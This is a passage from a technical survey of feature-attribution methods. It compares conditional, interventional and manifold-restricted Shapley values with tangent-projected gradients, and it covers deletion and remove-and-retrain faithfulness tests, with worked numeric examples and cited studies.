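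Their method, cc-Shapley, examines each feature in combination with others but uses a causal diagram to avoid crediting suppressors. In the diabetes example's diagram, both breakfast and diabetes affect glucose. When the method assesses breakfast, it treats glucose as if someone had set its value from outside, so breakfast no longer helps explain a high reading and gets no credit. When it assesses glucose, it still takes breakfast into account. The method requires a correct causal diagram, which usually takes expert knowledge, and inputs with a fixed meaning. Martin and Haufe therefore do not apply it to images, where the same pixel may show a dog in one photograph and grass in the next.

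## Shapley values for correlated features in health, credit and gene data

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley is a variant of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The members join in a random order, and each one's share is the average amount by which the earnings rise when that member joins. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the input features as the members and the model's output as the earnings. Let v(S), the value function, be the output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is then

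φᵢ = average over all orderings of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S contains the features that come before i. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output.

A model cannot run with features missing, so the value function needs a rule for filling them in. Two rules are common:

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

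The conditional rule draws the missing features from data points that match the known ones. The interventional rule draws them from the whole dataset regardless of the known ones, so it can combine one applicant's income with another's taxes. Researchers also call the conditional rule observational or on-manifold, and the interventional rule marginal or off-manifold. If the features are independent, the two rules give the same Shapley values.

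### Realistic queries without tangent vectors

Suppose the two oven thermometers read 150 degrees on average and 170 now, and the model is f = x₁. The conditional Shapley values are 10 and 10, because either reading determines the other and the thermometers therefore split the 20-degree difference equally. The interventional values are 20 and 0. For the model f = 11x₁ − 10x₂, the conditional values are still 10 and 10, but the interventional values are 220 and −200.

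Conditional Shapley values therefore share the main property of projected gradients, which is that models that agree on real data get equal explanations. But the choice between the two versions is about which inputs to query, not the direction of the resulting vector. For example, if the second thermometer's readings are twice as large as the first's, the data run in the direction (1, 2). Each thermometer still gets an attribution of 10, so the resulting vector (10, 10) is not tangent to the data.

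The loan classifiers show two more differences from projection. Suppose a woman has income 0.8 and taxes 0.32, in a population where half the people are women, the average income is 0.5 and the average taxes are 0.2. Her score is 0.87 below average under both classifiers.

| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional values, classifier A | −0.9 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Interventional values, classifier B | −0.9 | 1.23 | −1.2 |
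| Conditional values, A or B | −0.9 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Conditional Shapley values split the credit equally between income and taxes in any currency, whereas the split under projection depended on the units. They also give gender its full credit, which was lost when projecting onto the separate segments for men and women. These values compare an applicant with the whole population, so they don't need a tangent space and can handle features with only two values.

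### Mortality, loans and genes

Chen and colleagues compared the two versions on linear models. In a simulated example, the model was x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, all features followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and all three inputs equalled 1. With independent features, both versions give values of 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, the conditional values are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. The last two both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

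This sharing can extend to features outside the model. Chen and colleagues used survey data on 25,535 Americans to train a model that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. The model did not use body mass index, so that feature's interventional value was zero. When they included it in the list of features to explain, it received conditional credit because it correlates with the model's inputs, and the relative importance of the four inputs fell. An input's conditional value can therefore depend on which unused features the researcher lists.

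Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, then followed each ranking to replace up to ten features, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

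For a linear model, this result follows from the definition. The interventional value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average, which is how much the log-odds fall when someone sets the feature to its average, so no other ranking could do better on this test. But real applicants often cannot change one feature alone. Judging by the interventional values for classifier B, the woman in the table should reduce her taxes to the average, which on its own would raise her score by 1.2. If she did so by earning less, her score would fall by 0.03.

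In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear model whose training penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 causal genes at every position in the list than ranking them by interventional values.

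When several genes rise and fall together, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, which may include the causal one. A dropped gene has an interventional value of zero but can still have a nonzero conditional value. The conditional ranking therefore gives a biologist better candidates for laboratory tests, but it does not identify causes, because harmless genes that correlate with a causal one can also get credit.

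Changing the model worked about as well. When Chen and colleagues used interventional values for both models, Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated features, recovered more causal genes than Lasso. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Switching models is reasonable for a biologist, who can use any model that helps to find the genes, but not for a rejected loan applicant, who needs an explanation of the model that made the decision.

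### Should an unused feature get zero?

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) adopt an axiom called Dummy, which requires that features a model doesn't use get zero credit. They trained a Lasso model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict disease progression. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values still gave credit to the other seven. They warn that such credit could lead a fairness auditor to believe that a model uses a protected attribute when it does not. Their alternative, Baseline Shapley, fills in missing features from a single reference input. It satisfies Dummy but still runs the model on inputs that mix two people's data.

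Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the model. A person's income may affect their taxes, but only the entered numbers cause the model's output. Finding the effect of one entry therefore requires setting it by hand and leaving the others as they would have been, which is what the interventional rule does. The argument requires no knowledge of how the real attributes affect each other. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the SHAP software for computing Shapley values, defined these values conditionally but used the interventional version as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the correct definition.

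Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) take the opposite view in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on any change in output when the person's recorded sex is switched. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of people and was equally accurate. Its interventional value for sex was zero, but its conditional value stayed close to the original network's. Frye and colleagues see this as evidence that interventional values can hide a bias.

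The zero is still correct about the sex input, because fine-tuning suppressed the network's response to it. The conditional value shows that predictions still differ between men and women, because other inputs carry information about sex. But it would also be non-zero for a model that used only work experience, if men and women in the data differed in experience, so it can detect a disparity but not show whether the disparity is justified.

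Another experiment by Frye and colleagues is harder for defenders of interventional values to answer. In their synthetic data, each point has 20 features, which are normally all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the outliers, which make up one per cent of the points, the first five features take the opposite value from the rest. A detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest values. Interventional values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was lowest and for two-thirds when it was highest. Conditional values failed far less often. The interventional calculation fills in missing features independently, which creates new outliers that mix zeros and ones, and the detector's response to these becomes part of the explanation.

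Frye and colleagues also showed that, if a model predicts as well as possible, its conditional values measure how much each feature reveals about the outcome. They tested this on a model that predicted whether people had taken LSD from their survey answers about ten drugs. The conditional values closely matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each answer, which they measured by training 1,024 models, one for each subset of the ten answers.

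Chen and colleagues choose between interventional and conditional Shapley values according to the purpose of the explanation. They say explanations for a loan applicant should be "true to the model" and therefore use interventional values, while those for a biologist should be "true to the data" and use conditional values. The outlier experiment complicates this division, because an engineer who asks why the detector flagged a real point is asking about the model, but conditional values give the better answer. Interventional values suit someone who wants to know how the model responds when one entry changes and the others stay the same, for example because of a typing error.

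### Estimating conditional values

Conditional values also require estimating how the missing features vary given each set of known ones. Looking up matching patients fails when the features are continuous. If nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's exact measurements, knowing one measurement identifies the patient, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature then gets the same value, whatever the model. Averaging over similar patients avoids this, but the values depend on how similar the patients must be.

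Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared many estimators in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. They recommend assuming a standard type of distribution when it closely fits the data, and otherwise using either a generative model or a regression model similar in form to the one being explained.

Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) says that recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP default to the interventional version. Many users may therefore get interventional values without having chosen them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley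 explanation and asks researchers to report it.

### ManifoldShap

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, proposed a compromise called ManifoldShap. Its value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

where do(X_S = x_S) means that someone sets the known features by hand, and Z is a region of realistic inputs, such as all points where the data density exceeds a threshold. In the simplest case, one fills in the missing features as for interventional values, discards every completed input outside Z, and averages the model's output over the rest.

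If two models' outputs differ by at most δ throughout Z, their value functions also differ by at most δ for every set S. Each Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs of the value function, so the models' Shapley values differ by at most 2δ. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, theirs draws the missing features from a distribution as close as possible to the interventional one.

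They tested it on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only x₁. They then altered the model so that it also responded strongly to x₂ outside a region containing 99.9 per cent of the data. The table shows how often x₂ received the larger attribution across 500 points.

| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | More than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

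On the original model, conditional values ranked the unused feature first for more than 30 per cent of points. ManifoldShap thus traded a little accuracy on the original model for much more stability.

The compromise fails when features are almost duplicates. Suppose Z contains only pairs of thermometer readings that differ by less than a tenth of a degree. If the second thermometer reads 170, every completed input inside Z also has a first reading of about 170. For the model f = x₁, the unused second thermometer then gets half the credit, as in the conditional version. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy suffers when Z is sparse or has few dimensions, which is also when interventional queries are least realistic.

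They also repeated a known attack on two real datasets, one of 6,172 criminal defendants and one of American communities. The classifier based its decisions on race for realistic inputs and on two irrelevant columns, both correlated with race, for all others. Both interventional and conditional values ranked one of the irrelevant columns first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an irrelevant column first. However, the same estimate of Z determined both where the attacker altered the model and which inputs ManifoldShap discarded. A real attacker's estimate would probably differ from the auditor's, and *RelShap* (2026) notes that ManifoldShap's explanations may depend on the quality of the classifier that defines Z.

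### Retrained models and human reviewers

Neither version makes feature rankings stable when someone retrains a model on correlated features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete (without ties). They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

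They also show that switching to conditional values doesn't solve the problem when the features have equal causal effects. Suppose one training run produces the model x₁ and another produces x₂, and the two features follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The conditional values have a standard deviation of 0.72 for the feature the model uses and 0.40 for the other, so the features' order of importance still reverses between runs. The features tie only when the correlation reaches 1.

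Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging Shapley values over at least 25 models, which brought reversals below 1 per cent. They say that auditing a single model for proxy discrimination is a coin flip across training runs. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about the data or the training method from one model. But a reversal between two models may also correctly reflect that they use different features, which matters to an applicant rejected by one of them.

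The choice of version also seems to matter little for people's decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, showed eight kinds of Shapley explanation to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably improved accuracy compared with no explanation. Conditional values raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58 per cent, compared with a non-significant 11 per cent for interventional ones. The conditional explanations may have been at a disadvantage, because the study used a fast approximation that reproduced them less well. The approximation identified the same top feature as a slower calculation 63 per cent of the time for conditional values and 80 per cent for interventional ones.

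### Credit notices and fairness audits

American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) cites the official interpretation of the rules, under which the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored" and must include every principal reason. Conditional values can break the first requirement. For a woman with income 0.2, taxes get a conditional value of −0.015 under classifier A, which does not score taxes. Interventional values always meet the first requirement, but under classifier B they rank taxes above gender as the main reason for refusing the woman with income 0.8.

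*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) addresses both problems by comparing the applicant with reference applicants and replacing whole blocks of related fields at once. If income and taxes form one block, they always change together. When the woman is compared with an average reference applicant, her block gets 0.03 under both classifiers, and gender, at −0.9, is the only reason for refusal. However, the explanation no longer separates income from taxes. Fields in different blocks can also still be correlated, and if they are, some of the mixtures will be unrealistic.

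For audits, a protected attribute's own Shapley value is a poor test, whether interventional or conditional. The interventional value is zero for any model that leaves the attribute out, even one that relies on proxies, while the conditional value can be non-zero for a model that uses only legitimate factors. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes using all the Shapley values together in an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a second classifier trained to predict a person's group from the Shapley values of the model's decisions. If it does better than chance, the model treats the groups differently. This test can detect different treatment even when average outcomes are equal because the model favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another.

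The choice between the two versions may matter less for such a test. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compared them in a related detector on a census-income task. The two versions could give different values for individual people, but the differences largely vanished when the detector used the distribution of values across many people.

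A positive result from the inspector still needs interpretation. Either version would flag the hiring model that uses age only to make up for small print. The flag is correct under Ferrara's definition of equal treatment, because the model does use age, but removing age would make the model less fair.

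## Faint signals and small perturbations that the estimated manifold leaves out

The most serious objection to projecting gradients onto an estimated manifold is that projection can delete the part of the gradient that explains the model's predictions. Tangent projection requires researchers to decide how many dimensions the data have, which computing a Shapley value does not. They usually keep the directions in which the data vary most, but a model can depend on a direction in which the data hardly vary, and projection then removes that direction from the explanation.

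### A faint but perfect signal

Suppose each data point belongs to class y = 1 or y = −1, with equal probability, and has two inputs:

x₁ = y + noise, x₂ = 0.01y

where the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model f = 100x₂ is always right and ignores x₁. Its gradient is (0, 100).

A plot of these data looks like a line. The variance of x₁ is 2, the variance of x₂ is 0.0001 and their covariance is 0.01, so the direction of greatest variance is very close to (1, 0.005). That direction accounts for 99.9975 per cent of the total variance, and almost any rule for choosing the number of dimensions would stop at one. Projecting the gradient onto it gives about

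(0.5, 0.0025)

This vector points almost entirely at the input that the model ignores, and it has only 0.5 per cent of the gradient's length.

As before, the projected gradient correctly describes a different model, f(Π(x)), which first moves each data point to the fitted line. Its output is about 0.5x₁, which has the right sign for 84 per cent of the data. The model f is right every time because of the component that the projection deletes.

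As with the suppressor variable, the argument from underdetermination doesn't apply here, because any linear model that matches f on the data must have the weights (0, 100).

Rescaling the inputs helps only a little. If both have unit variance, the direction of greatest variance is (1, 1)/√2, and projection still gives half the credit to x₁. Using the exact manifold is worse. The data lie on two parallel lines, x₂ = 0.01 and x₂ = −0.01, and projecting onto either one removes the whole attribution, as with gender in the loan data. Keeping both dimensions preserves the signal, but projection then removes nothing. Conditional Shapley values do better, since they always give x₂ at least half the credit.

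Real images have many low-variance directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 216 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance in CIFAR10. The other 2,856 share the remaining 5 per cent, but variance doesn't measure whether a direction helps to tell cats from dogs. An autoencoder trained to minimise squared error is also biased against faint patterns, because reproducing them barely lowers the error.

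### Hospital tags and blurred backgrounds

A faint signal may also be a spurious cue, which the model shouldn't use. Spurious cues, such as a watermark or a hospital's tag on an X-ray, correlate with a class in the training data but have no real connection to the task. Finding them is one of the main reasons to explain an image classifier.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well attributions reveal spurious cues. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as dependent on the cue if adding the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes moved more than 85 per cent of those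 images into the class trained with the cue.

They then compared maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and a fourth method with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. On their scale, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. Scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. However, the appendix also lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for the bone-age networks with blur, on what appears to be the same measure, so the size of the gap between tag and blur is uncertain.

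The maps also gave false positives. When the tag appeared in an image, the similarity to the ideal ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 for maps of networks that ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of these networks scored slightly higher (0.76) than those of networks that depended on the tag (0.71).

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend using a dog classifier. When the classifier depended on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not people knew to look for such cues. The median was 2 only among people who had been warned and used a method that tests named concepts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal cues that the user doesn't know about.

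A rough calculation suggests what projection would do to the attributions of Adebayo and colleagues, who did not project them. Their X-rays had 299 by 299 pixels. Suppose a tag brightens 200 of those pixels by 1 in a fifth of the images. Its pixels change together, so the tag adds a variance of 200 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 in a single direction. If a typical pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25, the tag accounts for about 0.6 per cent of the total variance, and a manifold with a few hundred dimensions would probably include it. A watermark that brightens the same pixels by 0.02 accounts for only 0.0002 per cent. The estimated manifold would almost certainly leave the watermark out, even though a network could detect it perfectly in a corner that is otherwise black.

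Background blur is a harder case. Autoencoders tend to lose the same fine detail that blurring removes, so their reconstructions of a sharp and a blurred background may look much the same. Projection would then delete the network's response to the blur. It would probably most damage the cues that are hardest to see in an attribution map.

Experiments on reconstructed images, such as those of Bordt and colleagues, can't detect this damage. In the two-input example, reconstruction replaces each data point with its closest point on the fitted line, about (x₁, 0.005x₁). A classifier trained on these points can be right at most 84 per cent of the time. It doesn't respond to the perfect signal, so projection has no such response to delete. Training a second classifier on the original images would be a useful check. If it were clearly more accurate, the autoencoder would have removed something that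 helps to identify the class.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ordinary photographs contain faint signals other than tags and watermarks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed that some patterns in these photographs are too faint for people to notice but reliable enough for a network to learn from. They were trying to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

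They changed each training image very slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs called cats. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

| Training data | CIFAR10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
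| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because if every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. The new networks could therefore reach 43.7 per cent only by learning from the faint changes, and those changes must resemble patterns in real photographs.

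Ilyas and colleagues concluded that methods that impose human expectations on an explanation hide features the model uses. Tangent projection is such a method if the estimated manifold leaves these features out. The researchers did not measure tangential fractions, so their experiment doesn't show how much of these features projection would delete. But an autoencoder that compresses 3,072 pixel values to 144 numbers is unlikely to preserve many features that people can't see.

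They also explain why a good classifier can be so sensitive to faint patterns. If each class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ and the class means are μ and −μ, the best classifier uses the weights

w = Σ⁻¹μ

This formula divides by the variance within a class, so it gives a large weight to directions in which that variance is small. If x₂ in the earlier example has noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, the weights are 1/1 = 1 for x₁ and 0.01/0.000025 = 400 for x₂. This classifier is right 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for x₁ alone. But a typical input, (1, 0.01), has a score of 5, so lowering x₂ by 0.0125 moves it to the decision boundary. A classifier that used only x₁ would need a change of 1. Robust training reduces the large weight, which would lower accuracy in this example.

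Some faint patterns are also spurious cues. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes brittle features that are entangled with meaningful ones from brittle features that respond to artefacts of the dataset. An engineer would particularly want to know about the artefacts, since they may be missing from the images the network processes once deployed.

However, some sensitivity to tiny changes does not come from patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran made adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify real images.

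### Small changes that leave the manifold

Even if tiny changes can imitate real patterns, they can also lead off the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied this with artificial images, made by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Because they had generated the images, they could search for the closest image on the manifold to any adversarial example. It was almost always the original image, so the change had left the manifold nearly at right angles.

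High dimension alone would produce much the same result. Stutz and colleagues kept the letter and font fixed in this search, which left about six ways for the image to vary in a space of 784 pixels. A random change would also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold, with a tangential fraction of about √(6/784), or 0.09. So the finding doesn't show that networks are unusually sensitive in normal directions.

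It also does not contradict Ilyas and colleagues. In the two-input example, the data for y = 1 lie on the line x₂ = 0.01. Lowering x₂ by 0.02 moves a point perpendicular to that line and onto the other class's line, x₂ = −0.01. The change therefore leaves the manifold of one class while following a real difference between the classes.

Stutz and colleagues also searched for errors within the manifold by changing the numbers that generate an image. These errors were harder to find and looked like meaningful edits, such as removing the tail of an 8. They became rarer as the networks trained on more images and made fewer ordinary mistakes. Without adversarial training, more images hardly affected how often unrestricted changes fooled the letter classifiers. This could be because the data did not constrain the network's response in directions normal to the manifold, or because the network had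 learned faint patterns that the extra images only reinforced.

Melamed and colleagues proved that the first explanation is enough by itself. They studied two-layer ReLU networks whose training data lie exactly in a flat subspace. As with the loan classifiers, training leaves the normal component of the first-layer weights at its random starting value. With standard starting weights, the normal component of the gradient at any data point has, with high probability, a length of at least

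√(kℓ / 2md)

where ℓ of the d dimensions are normal to the data, and k of the m hidden units are active. If 95 per cent of the dimensions are normal and half the units are active, this is 0.49, however many inputs there are.

An input's length grows with the number of values in it, and is about 388 for 150,528 pixel values of around 1. If the network's output is 5 and the gradient stays constant, a normal step of about 10, or 3 per cent of the input's length, brings the output to zero. Melamed and colleagues give a rough estimate of this kind, then prove that if the normal dimensions far outnumber the hidden units, a step in the same normal direction can change the predicted class of any data point, with only the size of the step depending on the point. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, also prove for two-layer ReLU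 networks that a larger gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space makes a network more vulnerable off the manifold, without affecting its performance on new data from the same source.

A penalty on large weights removes this leftover component. Each training step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, 0.7 per cent remains after 50,000 steps. The weight on a faint but useful signal survives because training on the data keeps restoring it. So if a network still has a large normal gradient after long training with this penalty, much of that gradient may reflect something the network learned. This reasoning is secure only for two-layer networks and data on a flat manifold, since Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

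*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the sensitivity is widespread but does not establish whether the sensitive directions are tangent or normal to the data manifold. The paper reports 50 perpendicular directions around CIFAR10 test images in which a standard network's decision boundary is close. The changes needed to reach the boundary became noticeable to people only beyond the fiftieth direction, or at about the twentieth for an adversarially trained network. If the manifold of images in one class had only 20 dimensions, the 50 directions could not all be tangent to it, and on average at least 60 per cent of their squared length would be normal. If it had the 144 dimensions that Bordt and colleagues used, all 50 could fit in the tangent space.

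*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates both numbers of dimensions that matter here. The images that a standard CIFAR10 network confidently assigns to a class fill about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of that class fill only about 10. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust. But the measure behind these figures is

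(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

where the λs are the variances in the principal directions. Faint directions barely affect it. For the two-input data it gives 1.00005, as if x₂ did not exist. The estimate of 10 dimensions therefore can't show that the remaining directions contain no information about the class.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) varied the resolution of images. On one dataset, the mean squared change per pixel needed to alter a prediction fell from 0.00067 at resolution 64 to 0.00004 at resolution 400. The paper concludes that high dimension contributes to the vulnerability to small perturbations, but leaves open whether the main cause is geometry, the structure of real data or the networks themselves.

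### No data, little variance and later data

Defenders of projection have a good argument when the data truly never vary in a direction. If a pixel is black in every image, its weight is always multiplied by zero. Setting that weight to zero would not change any prediction the model has made, so the weight cannot help explain those predictions. In this case, it is reasonable for Bordt and colleagues to refuse to count the normal component as an explanation.

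The reply doesn't apply to the faint signal. If the model f didn't respond to x₂, it would score every data point 0 and couldn't tell the classes apart. Much of the disagreement comes from using "off-manifold" for three different situations.

| Situation | Example | Origin of the model's response | Effect of removing the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data at all | A pixel that is always black | Mostly the starting weights | None on past predictions |
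| Little variance | The input x₂ = 0.01y | Training | Can change many past predictions |
| Data met only after deployment | Taxes that no longer match income | Starting weights, or a rule that the training data did not test | None on past predictions, but it changes later ones |

A direction can move from the first row to the last when the data change. Suppose a hospital trains a linear classifier on X-rays whose corners are always black, and the weights on the corner pixels keep their random starting values, which have a standard deviation of 0.03. A year later, a new machine prints the date in the corner and brightens 400 of those pixels by 1. The classifier's score typically shifts by 0.03 × √400 = 0.6. The engineer who installs the new machine therefore needs to consider the corner weights, even though a doctor reviewing last year's diagnoses could safely ignore them.

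An estimated tangent space doesn't distinguish between these situations, because it puts every direction it leaves out into the same normal component. Researchers can sometimes separate them with other evidence. An encoding rule or a pixel that never changes identifies a direction with no data. To look for faint signals, researchers can run the model on both the original inputs and their reconstructions. If the predictions agree, the discarded detail did not matter for those inputs. If they differ, the model may have used a faint signal, or the blur in the reconstructions may have affected its predictions. Data that appear only after deployment are the hardest to anticipate, because tests on the training set cannot reveal later changes, such as a hospital buying a machine that prints the date.

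## Deletion and retraining tests of faithfulness

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network in advance, so researchers use indirect tests to compare attribution methods. They remove the inputs that a method ranks highest, retrain the network without those inputs, randomise the network's weights, or create data for which they know the correct attribution. Most of these tests favour one side of the dispute over projection.

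### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, researchers remove features from an input in order of attribution, highest first, and record the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and adds features in the same order, so a larger area is better.

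Removing a feature really means replacing its value, and the choice of replacement can determine which ranking wins. Take a model with three inputs, each with an average of zero. The first two are equal in all real data, and the third is independent of them:

f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃

At the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 3. The full gradient is (3, −2, 2), so the removal order is x₁, x₃, x₂. The projected gradient is (0.5, 0.5, 2), so the order is x₃, x₁, x₂ if the tie is broken in favor of x₁. The table compares replacing each removed input with zero and replacing it with its expected value given the remaining inputs.

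| Replacement | Ranking | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Full gradient | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Zero | Projected gradient | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected value | Full gradient | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Expected value | Projected gradient | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The full gradient scores better when removed features are set to zero. Removing x₁ then creates the input (0, 1, 1), which never occurs in real data, and the mismatch between x₁ and x₂ changes the model's output sharply. The projected gradient scores better when removed features are replaced with their expected values, because x₁ can be recovered from x₂ and removing x₁ alone doesn't change the output.

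Neither win is independent evidence of faithfulness. Replacing features with zero measures the model's reliance on them anywhere in input space, which the full gradient describes. Replacing them with realistic values measures reliance only on realistic inputs, which the projected gradient describes. Under realistic replacement, any two models that agree on real data have the same deletion curve for a given feature ranking, so the test cannot detect a response that projection wrongly removed.

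Filling the gaps with a generative model favours on-manifold attributions in the same way and adds the generator's errors. If this step passes the whole image through an autoencoder that fails to reproduce a watermark, the network's response to the watermark disappears before the test removes anything.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, recommends keeping perturbations on the data manifold because it considers a model's behaviour off the manifold to be extrapolation. It suggests filling in features with a generative model or using conditional Shapley values, but warns that the generative model also needs checking. This is good advice for explaining which features mattered in a real input, but it does not help an engineer who wants to know what happens when one of two matching thermometers breaks.

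The taxonomy also overstates the evidence against ordinary deletion. It cites *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) as showing that unfamiliar inputs can entirely explain an attribution's apparent faithfulness. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on similarly damaged images reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the useful information was still there. The result shows that a fall in the original network's accuracy can come from unfamiliar images as well as lost information, and a deletion curve alone cannot separate the two.

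Insertion has a similar weakness. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised attribution maps directly for insertion score and obtained the highest scores in its comparison. When the same procedure started from an all-black image, it made convolutional networks predict the requested class for at least 92.8 per cent of targets. Such an image contains no evidence for any class, so the procedure must have created the patterns that drove the predictions.

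### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain to deal with unfamiliar images. They compute attributions for every training and test image, replace a chosen share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train new networks on the altered images. An attribution method scores better when the new networks are less accurate. These networks can learn to ignore the replacement colour, but they are not the network the attributions explain. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes the test as more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset.

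The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate the test show this difference. Each example has 16 inputs:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The class depends on whether z is positive, and only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four inputs contain the signal. The disturbance η affects all 16. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which removes the other 12 inputs first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the four signal inputs. They concluded that retraining had exposed a bad ranking.

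However, those 12 inputs are suppressor variables. The original model uses them to help cancel the disturbance, which is about ten times as strong as the signal, so the deletion test correctly detected that the model relied on them. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance with the four remaining inputs. Retraining therefore showed that the 12 inputs were dispensable, which is consistent with the original model using them.

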